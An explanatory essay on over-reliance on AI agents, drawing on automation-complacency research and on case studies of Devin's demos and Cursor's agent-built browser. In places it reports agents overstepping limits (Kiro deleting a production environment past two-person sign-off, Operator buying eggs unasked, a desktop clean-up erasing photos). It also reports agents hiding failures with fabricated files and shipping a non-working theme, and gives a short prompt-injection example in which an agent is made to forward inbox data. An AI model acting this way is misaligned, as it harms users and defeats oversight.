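# Over-delegation to AI agents and misjudged reliance on their competence

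## What it means to rely too much on an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task for a user. People use agents to write and run code, organize files, answer customers, shop and handle email. Over-delegation means giving an agent tasks, access or freedom from checking that its reliability doesn't justify. People also make the opposite mistake when they do by hand, or check line by line, work that an agent would have done well enough.

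People trusted machines too much or too little long before language models existed. Psychologists and engineers spent decades studying both mistakes in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research. Unlike those machines, agents take on an open-ended range of tasks, and people without an operator's training assign those tasks in everyday language.

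### Sorting a mailbox

Suppose a person has a thousand unread messages and wants the junk deleted and the important ones flagged. A chatbot can only advise. The person pastes in some messages, the chatbot replies with a list that sorts them into groups, and the person deletes the junk in the mail program. If the chatbot has listed a letter from the tax office as junk, nothing has been deleted yet, and the person may notice the mistake while going through the messages. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from chatbots to agents as a move from answering to acting.

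With an agent, the same person types one sentence, "Clean up my inbox, get rid of the junk, flag anything that needs a reply." The product sends it to the language model with a description of the available tools, which might include search, read, label, archive, delete and send. The model outputs a request to run one of the tools, such as a search for unread mail. Ordinary software runs the search on the mail server using an access token, a string that lets whoever holds it act on the account within its permissions. The results go into the model's next input, the model produces another request, and so on. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from a software security non-profit, describes repeated calls in which earlier output steers later ones as typical of agents. The model eventually produces a message telling the user that 600 emails were deleted, 380 archived and 20 flagged,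 but the deletions have already happened by then.

The instruction left a good deal open, including whether a newsletter from a museum the person belongs to is junk, and whether "get rid of" means the trash folder or permanent deletion. The person never clarified, so the agent's actions settled these points. Mittal and colleagues consider this unavoidable because people state tasks loosely and in general terms. They therefore treat delegation as handing an agent both a task and the authority to decide how to carry it out.

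*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also counts the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation. That suits delegation between people, where an employee can answer for a mistake. It suits the mailbox example less well, because the user gives the agent the authority to delete mail but still has to deal with the missing tax letter.

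### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the agent delete mail without looking at the list, while trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (in the review, a machine or another person) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The review uses a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a machine and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

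People may also rely on an agent they don't trust much, as when someone with ten minutes before a flight lets it handle their email unchecked. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the coding agents they use. How closely participants checked an agent's work depended on their trust in it, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. A company that asks users only how much they trust its agent will therefore learn rather little about how they rely on it, and a warning that lowers their trust may not lead users in a hurry to check its work more closely.

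Parasuraman and Riley supplied terms for the behaviour itself in 1997. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to miss failures or make biased decisions. (The word implies no bad intent here, though in current writing on AI it often means crime.) *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, which Parasuraman and Riley trace mostly to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and the alarm sounds wrongly in one out of every twenty fault-free hours. Over a thousand hours, the crew hears about fifty false alarms and one real one, and eventually someone disconnects the alarm.

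Their fourth term, *abuse*, applies to designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, so the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so a user's bad habit may result from someone else's design decision.

Lee and See connect trust to reliance through calibration, the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds capability, leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, or trust that falls short of capability, leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. For an AI agent,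 calibration is the match between how reliable the user believes it to be and how reliable it is on the task at hand.

Lee and See describe two ways that trust can fail to match a system's capability. Trust has poor *resolution* when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low *specificity* when a person holds one opinion of the whole system, regardless of the function or the moment. For example, trust based on the belief that "the agent is good with email" has low specificity, because the agent may be excellent at spotting newsletters but poor at judging which messages from a solicitor still matter. Matching trust to capability is harder with language models than it was with autopilots, because language models have jagged reliability, succeeding at some tasks and failing at others that look equally hard or easier to a person.

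Even a perfectly calibrated user must also consider the stakes when deciding whether to rely on an agent. Reliance is appropriate exactly when it gives a better expected result than not relying. Suppose sorting a thousand messages by hand takes two hours, and the agent misfiles ten of them. If those ten are in the trash folder and each takes three minutes to find and restore, the user loses half an hour but still saves ninety minutes overall. If the agent deletes messages permanently, and just one of the ten is a document that takes a working day to replace, the user would have done better to sort the mail by hand. For this sort of reason, Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the task features that should govern delegation. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one.

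### How over-delegation happens

The simplest form of over-reliance is giving an agent a task it cannot do reliably. For example, an agent cleaning up a mailbox might be able to delete advertisements reliably but not to decide which old contracts nobody will need again, because that depends on facts that are not in the mailbox.

Another form of over-reliance is to stop monitoring the agent. The user reads every list of deletions in the first week, finds nothing wrong, and by the fourth week reads none of them. Psychologists call this automation complacency. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public databases, including the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. He died when his car drove under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip, and his hands were on the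 wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

An agent can also have more access than its job requires. Google publishes the permission levels, or scopes, that an app can request for a Gmail account. One lets an app only view messages and settings. A wider one lets it read, write and send mail, but not permanently delete messages without first moving them to the trash. The widest also lets it bypass the trash, and Google tells developers to request it only if their app needs to do that. The developer chooses the scope, and the user sees it once, on a consent screen at installation. A mail-sorting agent would need the middle level, which allows it to send mail even if the user doesn't want it to.

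Broad access is dangerous even when the agent sorts mail flawlessly. OWASP's guide describes an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming messages but whose mail plug-in can also send them. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions. The model treats them as part of its task, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. A read-only plug-in, a read-only token or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this. OWASP calls this category of risk excessive agency, and it rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of its list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

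In the mailbox example, the three problems make one another worse. The agent handles newsletters well, so the user stops reading the lists. Since nothing has gone wrong, the user widens the instruction from newsletters to everything older than a year. The token has allowed permanent deletion since installation, which did no harm while the agent was deleting advertisements. When the agent misjudges a folder of contracts, nobody catches the error, and the contracts can't be recovered from the trash. A narrower task, a quick check of the list or a token that didn't allow permanent deletion would each have kept the mistake minor.

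### The cost of relying too little

Under-reliance is failing to use an agent when using it would have given a better expected result. On the figures above, a user who still sorts messages by hand when the agent can only move them to the trash loses ninety minutes each time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) attribute under-reliance to people overrating their own ability, remembering a machine's past errors, or being uneasy with automation. Incident databases record the deleted folder but not the time lost to needless filing, so the public record probably makes overreliance look like a larger share of the problem than it is.

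Some people delegate a task to an agent and then watch every step. Mittal and colleagues open with a forum user who supervises most of an agent's actions and finds that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone. This is under-reliance if the agent rarely strays, because the supervision then wastes time. But if the agent strays as often as this user reports, the supervision is justified, and the sensible conclusion is to stop delegating that task.

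### User, agent and product

Some bad outcomes come from the agent or the product rather than the user's judgement. An agent can act against a clear instruction, and a product can hide information the user needs. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, which was a reasonable task to delegate, but it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Another user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs was gone. Better-calibrated trust might have led that user to back up the files first, but a visible list of the files being removed would have helped more.

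Many cases involve more than one kind of failure. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was fixing a bug using an engineer's elevated access. It deleted and recreated the whole environment, and a service of Amazon's cloud division in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. Changes to production, the live system that customers use, normally needed sign-off from two people, but the engineer's access let the agent bypass that rule. One can fault whoever gave the agent that much access for a routine repair, the agent for making such a drastic repair, or the company for a control that treated the agent as if it were the engineer. Amazon tightened the review requirements afterwards.

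Wang and colleagues conclude from the incidents they collected that the form a failure takes depends less often on the model's competence than on how the deployment is set up: how much the agent completes before a person is next involved, and whether anyone can reverse the result. They also point out that a prohibition typed into the prompt is text like the task itself and restricts the agent no more than the rest of the prompt does, whereas withholding a permission prevents the action. This second point seems right, and users who type "don't delete anything important" often misjudge how much protection it gives them. The larger conclusion needs some care because the paper includes only incidents in which the failure arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it, a choice that to some extent guaranteed the set-up a prominent role. Wang and colleagues also say that their counts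 do not show how common each failure is.

### Overreliance on language models

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. Like Lee and See, they treat it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, and they add that it is usually unintentional. They group its likely causes under model, system and user:

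- **The model:** human-like and agreeable language, and a confident tone that stays the same whether the content is right or wrong. "Your inbox is clean" reads identically in both cases.
- **The system:** interfaces that give no sign of uncertainty and put nothing in the user's way, such as an extra click before a consequential step.
- **The user:** limited time and attention, little expertise in the task, and a tendency to carry over a success in one domain to another where the model is weaker.

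In much of the research behind this list, people accepted or rejected single answers, often a label or a true-or-false judgement, so applying the findings to agents requires some extrapolation. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence on harm, which they attribute to a lack of good measures.

They also propose to judge reliance by outcomes. A person overrelies if they use the model and miss the goal, and underrelies if they miss the goal without the model but would have reached it with the model's help. This works for open-ended tasks that have no correct answer to compare with. In a single case, however, it can treat bad luck as overreliance, because someone who sensibly uses an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 counts as overrelying the one time it fails. It also misses the underreliance of someone who spends an afternoon sorting their mailbox perfectly by hand,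 unless saving time was part of the goal. Judging by expected results handles both cases better, but it requires an estimate of the agent's reliability, which users tend to lack.

Ibrahim and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because rarer errors in more convincing output are harder to detect. The mailbox example partly supports this view and partly supports the hope that better models will reduce the problem. If the agent misfiles one message in ten thousand, and one misfiled message in ten loses the user a working day, the expected loss on a thousand messages is about five minutes. Checking the list for twenty minutes would then waste time, so not checking is appropriate reliance. But a user who doesn't check will also be slow to notice if the error rate rises, for example after a software update or when the agent gets access to a work account full of contracts.

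## The 1993 flight simulator experiment and automation complacency

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and strongly motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for research into this, and in 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the results of his "clock test". People watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews from the US National Research Council. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

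A telephone call in mid-session, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, also covers a long dispute over what declines. The dispute draws on signal detection theory, in which each glance gives the watcher some evidence that a signal is present. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve when a signal is present and another, overlapping curve when it is absent, and the watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves divided by their standard deviation.

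Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold lies halfway between the centres. The watcher then catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of ordinary moments. If signals become harder to tell apart from ordinary moments, so that d′ falls to 1.5 while the threshold stays put, detection falls to 69% and false alarms stay at 16%. If the watcher instead becomes reluctant to report and raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, detection falls to the same 69%, but false alarms drop to 7%. Experiments in the 1960s found evidence for both explanations. Some researchers suggested that people stop attending to the display for periods, which also reduces both detections and false alarms. The remedy for someone supervising a machine depends on whether they have stopped looking and need a reason to look, or see something odd but let it pass and need to become readier to object.

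### Three tasks on one screen

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had nothing else to do, a pilot using automation has plenty to do, and the automation normally catches faults before the pilot needs to. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people in a similar position for four half-hour sessions on a PC-based flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail the method used with 24 people, apparently in the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments.

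Each participant worked in three windows on one monitor. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the second, they switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and now and then a pump stopped working for a minute. The third showed four temperature and pressure meters managed by software. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its meter. Normally the software detected the shift, a red light came on, and the pointer was back in place within four seconds. When the software missed the shift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

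The experimenters varied how often the software failed. For one group, its reliability stayed constant. Half of these people had software that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and the other half had software that caught nine (56.25%). For the other group, reliability alternated between the two levels from one block to the next. The experimenters told all participants beforehand that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

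After the fourth block, participants whose software alternated in reliability caught more than 80% of its failures, while the rate for those whose software had constant reliability stayed low. The gap was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes but was in each of the eleven blocks that followed. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the software off, so participants had to find all sixteen faults in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still didn't reach the level of the alternating group.

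The two groups faced the same number of failures on average, so more practice at catching them can't explain the difference. More surprisingly, within the constant group, whether the software missed two of the 16 faults in a block or seven made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. With 24 people spread over several schedules, though, the experimenters could have missed a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of consistency from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness. In her account, people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and each similar encounter strengthens that view. Alternating reliability would have kept people from settling on a fixed view.

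Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring the meters was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability schedule, so the failures themselves were easy to see. Mackworth's watchers also had a single task and still got worse, but they had to catch one double step of a clock hand, which is much harder to notice than a pointer that stays off centre for ten seconds. The simulator's failures were also frequent, and research on vigilance has found that people detect signals better when they are longer or more frequent. The single-task result is therefore weak evidence about how well someone would catch one brief, subtle error after waiting all afternoon.

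### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments of the following two decades and explained complacency mainly in terms of attention. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The fuel tanks need adjustment every few seconds and visibly drift if neglected, while the meters usually need no intervention. An operator who shifts a little attention from the meters to the fuel sees the fuel improve and, most of the time, sees nothing go wrong with the meters, so the shift seems to work and the operator repeats it. On this account, complacency can develop without laziness or indifference, from an ordinary effort to do several jobs well.

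This also helps explain why a 1989 experiment with a simulated air traffic control display did not show that a computer aid made people worse at detecting the conflicts it missed. Watching the display was the participants' main job, so they had little reason to look elsewhere.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. Both groups also showed a related error, automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook something because the aid didn't flag it. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had somewhat more success with training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They gave people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant and let some of them experience wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked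 the aid's advice more thoroughly, although still not thoroughly enough. Telling people that a machine can fail seems to do less than letting them see it fail, which fits the simulator result, since everyone in that experiment had been warned.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone don't show that the participants were complacent. Even the best way of dividing attention among several instruments leaves each one unwatched part of the time. In the simulator, a person who glanced at the meters once every 12.5 seconds would catch about 80% of ten-second faults, and one who glanced every 20 seconds would catch half. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much the glances interfere with the other tasks. A missed failure shows complacency only if the person looked less often than was optimal.

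The objection has some force against the 1993 experiment. The experimenters had told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, no missed fault had serious consequences, and nobody had worked out how often participants should ideally have checked the automation. But participants whose automation alternated in reliability caught far more failures while doing no worse at tracking or fuel management. The constant-reliability group could apparently have checked more often without measurably harming its other tasks, so its rate is hard to defend as optimal.

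Later researchers answered the objection more directly by recording what people looked at. Bahner and colleagues counted the readings that each participant opened before accepting a diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to verify it. Participants opened too few, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked especially poorly. With AI agents, too, the log of what a user opened is better evidence of complacency than one missed error. A user who checks one file in ten because the stakes are low may be choosing sensibly, even though they will sometimes miss a bad one.

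### Bainbridge's ironies

Even an operator who is watching may no longer know what to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants such as chemical works, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the process and take over in emergencies. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. They also lack knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator facing a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

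A company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster than a person can, the operator can't follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge doubted that requiring operators to keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. The most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

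Some operators relied on automation too little. At one plant Bainbridge knew, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. They may have done this partly to stay able to run it themselves.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments on this trade-off, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counts as more automated if it chooses an action rather than only analysing information, or if it acts alone rather than waiting for approval. The analysts used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. With more automation, routine performance improved (average tau +0.51), but people were less aware of what was going on (−0.29) and performed worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over (−0.34).

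The trade-off was sharpest in experiments that compared automation that only informed people with automation that also selected actions. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The analysts chose this group of six experiments after seeing the data, and only nine of all 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is based on very little data. The participants were students in 14 of the 18. The direction of these correlations still makes sense, because people who must choose each action have to keep track of the situation, and an AI agent takes over that choice almost by definition.

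### From the simulator to AI agents

Like a participant in the simulator, a developer who starts a coding agent and then answers email has other work that demands attention while supervising something that mostly succeeds. Detection also fell during coding sessions in a test of 1,053 people who approved an agent's commands. The single-task result is of little practical use, because someone who only watches an agent gives up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

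The differences make it harder to say how large the effect will be.

| | Flight simulator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Resets four meters | Takes an open-ended range of actions with tools |
| What a failure looks like | A pointer off centre | An ordinary-looking command, a missing file or a false sentence in a report |
| Where the person looks | One fixed window | Messages, files, logs and outside services |
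| Time to notice | Ten seconds | From seconds to months |
| After a miss | The fault clears itself | The effect often remains |

Participants in the simulator could judge a pointer at a glance, but to judge whether an agent was right to delete a folder, a user must know what was in it and who might need it. The agent may also write the report the user relies on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. The simulator's green light also stayed on when the software failed, but the pointer still showed the fault correctly. A user can't correct for a misleading report just by reading it more often.

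Other differences help the user. An agent's log remains available after the action, so the user can check it when rested. A reversible error caught hours later may do no more harm than one caught at once. The vigilance decrement then matters less, because the user doesn't have to wait for a brief signal. This only works if the error can still be undone and the user reads the log.

The experiment's finding on consistency could mean either that agents keep users alert or that they make users complacent. Agents have uneven reliability, which resembles the alternating condition that kept people alert. But in the simulator, reliability changed every ten minutes on one unchanging task, and when a participant caught a failure, the pointer immediately jumped back to the centre to confirm it. An agent's weak spots are scattered across different kinds of task, and the user may learn about a failure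 much later or never. An agent that fails unpredictably but invisibly could therefore seem as steady as the constant-reliability software did. If so, showing users its past errors on the same kind of task should help more than a general notice that it can make mistakes. That is a guess based on the simulator and on Bahner and colleagues' training result, and experiments with agents would have to test it.

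### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

The simulator participants caught failures well when monitoring was their only task, so their problem was attention rather than ability. In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim about agents that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use AI systems for long periods lose the critical judgement, awareness and expertise needed to supervise them. If so, giving complacent users more time to check would not fully solve the problem, because they would have become worse at checking.

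Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who report that supervising agents is stultifying and that they struggle to stay engaged. They also cite studies in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Another study they cite used EEG and found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also draw on older automation research, including Bainbridge's paper.

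The self-reports and developer studies support the claim that oversight is often poor, but they don't by themselves show that using agents makes it worse. A developer might have taken the same shortcuts on the first day, or when reviewing a colleague's code. The EEG result comes from people who were using the tool at the time, so the lower connectivity may reflect less effort on that essay rather than a lasting loss of ability. The older research makes skill loss plausible, since someone who stops writing code gets less practice at noticing what is wrong with it. But a lasting decline in people's ability to supervise agents is an inference from that research.

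A direct test would follow people for months, some using agents heavily and others doing the same work by hand. Both groups would then search for the same errors in an agent's work, with ample time and no competing task. If heavy users did as well as the others, the errors they miss at work would probably be due to inattention, and scheduled time for review could fix much of the problem. If they did worse, they would need regular practice doing the work by hand.

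Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a feedback loop. A tired user approves plans that read smoothly, the developer counts those approvals as successes when training the next model, and that model produces plans that are even smoother and easier to skim. Each step is possible, and developers do train models on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and present no measurement of the whole loop. Developers could weaken it by checking whether approved actions were correct before counting them as successes.

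They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents just as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Users would have a better chance of adapting if they found out quickly and clearly when an agent had made a mistake.

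One of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the user catches them, which would measure oversight and provide some of that feedback. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting the system. An organisation could reduce that risk by telling users immediately afterwards which errors it planted, and by planting them only where a missed one can't reach a live system.

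## The launch of Devin and what demonstrations teach users

People often form an opinion of an agent from a video published by its developer, before they delegate anything to it. On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), a post by the company's chief executive, included seven examples of Devin's work. In one, Devin built a website that runs the Game of Life and put it online. In another, it fixed a bug in an open-source algebra library. In the last, Wu wrote that Devin could do "real jobs" on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. Most readers couldn't check any of this because Cognition was giving access only to a few early users.

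The post also gave Devin's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code as it stood at the time. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that go with the project's own fix. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the benchmark. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that was told which files to edit. Those earlier models wrote their changes in one go, whereas Devin could run the code, read the errors and try again.

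This was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven. The videos showed seven successes out of seven. If Cognition had picked seven tasks at random, each with a 13.86% chance of success, the chance of seven successes would have been about one in a million. So the company must have picked easier tasks, recorded more attempts than it showed, or both. It could have done either without faking anything. At that success rate, seven successes take about 50 attempts on average, which is not many for a company preparing a launch.

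### The freelance job

In April 2024 the software developer Carl Brown went through the Upwork video on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* identifies him as the main critic, and 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises his objections and those of others. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the advertisement's first sentence, which didn't mention instructions, and told it to figure the job out. Devin wrote code, ran a model and compiled a report.

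One of the errors Devin fixed was in a file it had created itself. The work took many hours, while Brown answered the client's actual question in about 30 minutes. Devansh, an AI researcher, noticed the words "road damage" in the video's search box, which suggests that someone at Cognition had searched for a suitable job. 80 Level fairly points out that companies often choose their examples for promotional material.

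None of this shows the recording was fake. Devin did get a model running, which was impressive in early 2024. But viewers could easily conclude that Devin could take a job from a client and deliver what the client wanted. The video gave no evidence of that, because a person had already decided, wrongly, which part of the request mattered.

### What outsiders found

Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024, and independent tests soon followed. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI reported giving it ten tasks on a chat application. Devin fully completed the simplest task and partly completed one other, at a total cost of $212.

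Answer.AI, a research lab whose staff routinely try out AI tools for developers, ran a larger test. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a promising start. Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. It then built a tool for tracking the positions of planets, following instructions that a team member sent from his phone. The team moved on to more ambitious work, and after a month Devin had succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks and failed at 14, with inconclusive results on the other 3. All five attempts to change an existing project failed.

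The failures took up a lot of time. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service didn't support, and made up features the service didn't have. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. Another asked for a colour theme and got one that looked right, but when he tried to modify it, he found that the theme did nothing and the colours were the defaults. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and tasks similar to the early successes failed.

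TweakTown's headline figure of 85% counts the three inconclusive tasks as failures. The sample was also small. Three successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and the tasks were ones the team happened to want done. The match between this 15% and Devin's 14% on SWE-bench is therefore partly luck. Even so, the benchmark score would have given users a much better idea of what to expect than the March 2024 videos did.

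Cognition has publicly described Devin as working alongside people. Wu's launch post called it a "teammate" that could complete tasks for the user to review. According to DigitalToday reporter Hong, Wu told TechCrunch in May 2026 that the company had never thought of Devin as replacing humans. That statement is consistent with the text of the launch post, though less so with its title, and it doesn't address the criticisms of the Upwork video.

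Devin has since done well commercially. Metacast's *Scott Wu, Cognition* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview, gives annualised revenue of $1 million in September 2024 and $73 million in June 2025, and a valuation of $26 billion in May 2026. Those figures suggest that many companies found uses for Devin, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. Rival agents improved greatly over the same period. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the benchmark whose tasks human reviewers had checked for fairness. A developer who last tried an agent in January 2025 would now rely on agents far too little.

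### How a true recording misleads

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time, and its developer records ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the developer has about a 97% chance of getting at least one good recording. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to produce one too.

A viewer of the video therefore learns very little about which of these agents they are watching. If they began by thinking the two equally likely, they should give the better agent a probability of 1/(1 + 0.97), or about 51%. If the developer had instead announced one attempt in advance and shown it whatever happened, the same footage of a success would have raised that probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

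This assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent always fails at a task, extra takes won't help, so an honest recording shows that the agent can sometimes do that task. But the developer can also try ten different tasks once each and show only those that worked. The viewer then tends to draw a conclusion about the whole category, such as "it can do freelance programming". That is a poor inference because agents have jagged reliability, and the Answer.AI team made a similar one from its own early successes.

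People can also help the agent off camera. In the extreme case, they do its work. According to a popular story, the start-up Builder.ai had 700 engineers posing as AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* disputes this, partly because people typing out code would make the product suspiciously slow. More ordinary help is easier to hide. Someone can reword the request, supply a missing password, restart a failed run or edit out the hours of waiting. In the Upwork video, Cognition shortened the request, which changed the job.

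A video that shows only successes also leaves out what failure looks like. Someone who has only watched Devin succeed won't know to check whether it has spent a day on an impossible task or delivered a theme that has no effect. A more useful launch video would include a typical failure and how long it took someone to notice it. It would also give the number of attempts, how the developer chose the tasks and every time a person stepped in.

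Developers have little reason to volunteer all this, because the video is also meant to attract investors and recruits. *Anatomy of a Viral Product Video*, a commentary on the Devin launch, cites research finding that start-ups that promised to "disrupt" attracted more money and talent than those that promised to "build".

### Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, the maker of a popular AI code editor, described an experiment in which hundreds of agents wrote a web browser from scratch. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, which Cursor made public.

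Two days later a developer who writes as embedding-shapes published *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). The browser's code would not compile into a working program. The attempt stopped with 34 errors, and embedding-shapes found no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 changes. Cursor's post included a video of the browser but didn't identify a version that readers could run to reproduce it. As embedding-shapes acknowledged, the post never stated that the browser worked. Readers had to infer that from the phrase "building a web browser from scratch", the footage and the amount of code.

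Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes this in its first lines, but its headline says the agents built and ran a browser for a week "with no human help". People who read only the headline would not have seen Truell's qualification.

The browser was real, however. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had tried it by 23 January, as he mentions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), his interview with the engineer behind it. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports that embedding-shapes then built a rival in three days with a single coding agent, using 20,000 lines of code against roughly 1.6 million for Cursor's. Willison installed the rival, tried it on his own blog and was very impressed.

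Readers who took Cursor's post at face value would have expected too much of a swarm of unsupervised agents. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the compiler errors that agents can't build browsers, as the critic proved within two weeks. A person directed the agent throughout the successful project, and no one would have guessed from the million lines or the headline that this mattered.

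### Autonowashing

Carmakers faced a similar complaint earlier. In 2020 the researcher Liza Dixon coined the term *autonowashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for marketing that misrepresents how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. She was writing about driver assistance systems, which steer and brake the car but require the driver to keep watching the road. Dixon argued that product names, advertisements and press coverage lead drivers to trust these systems too much and therefore misuse them.

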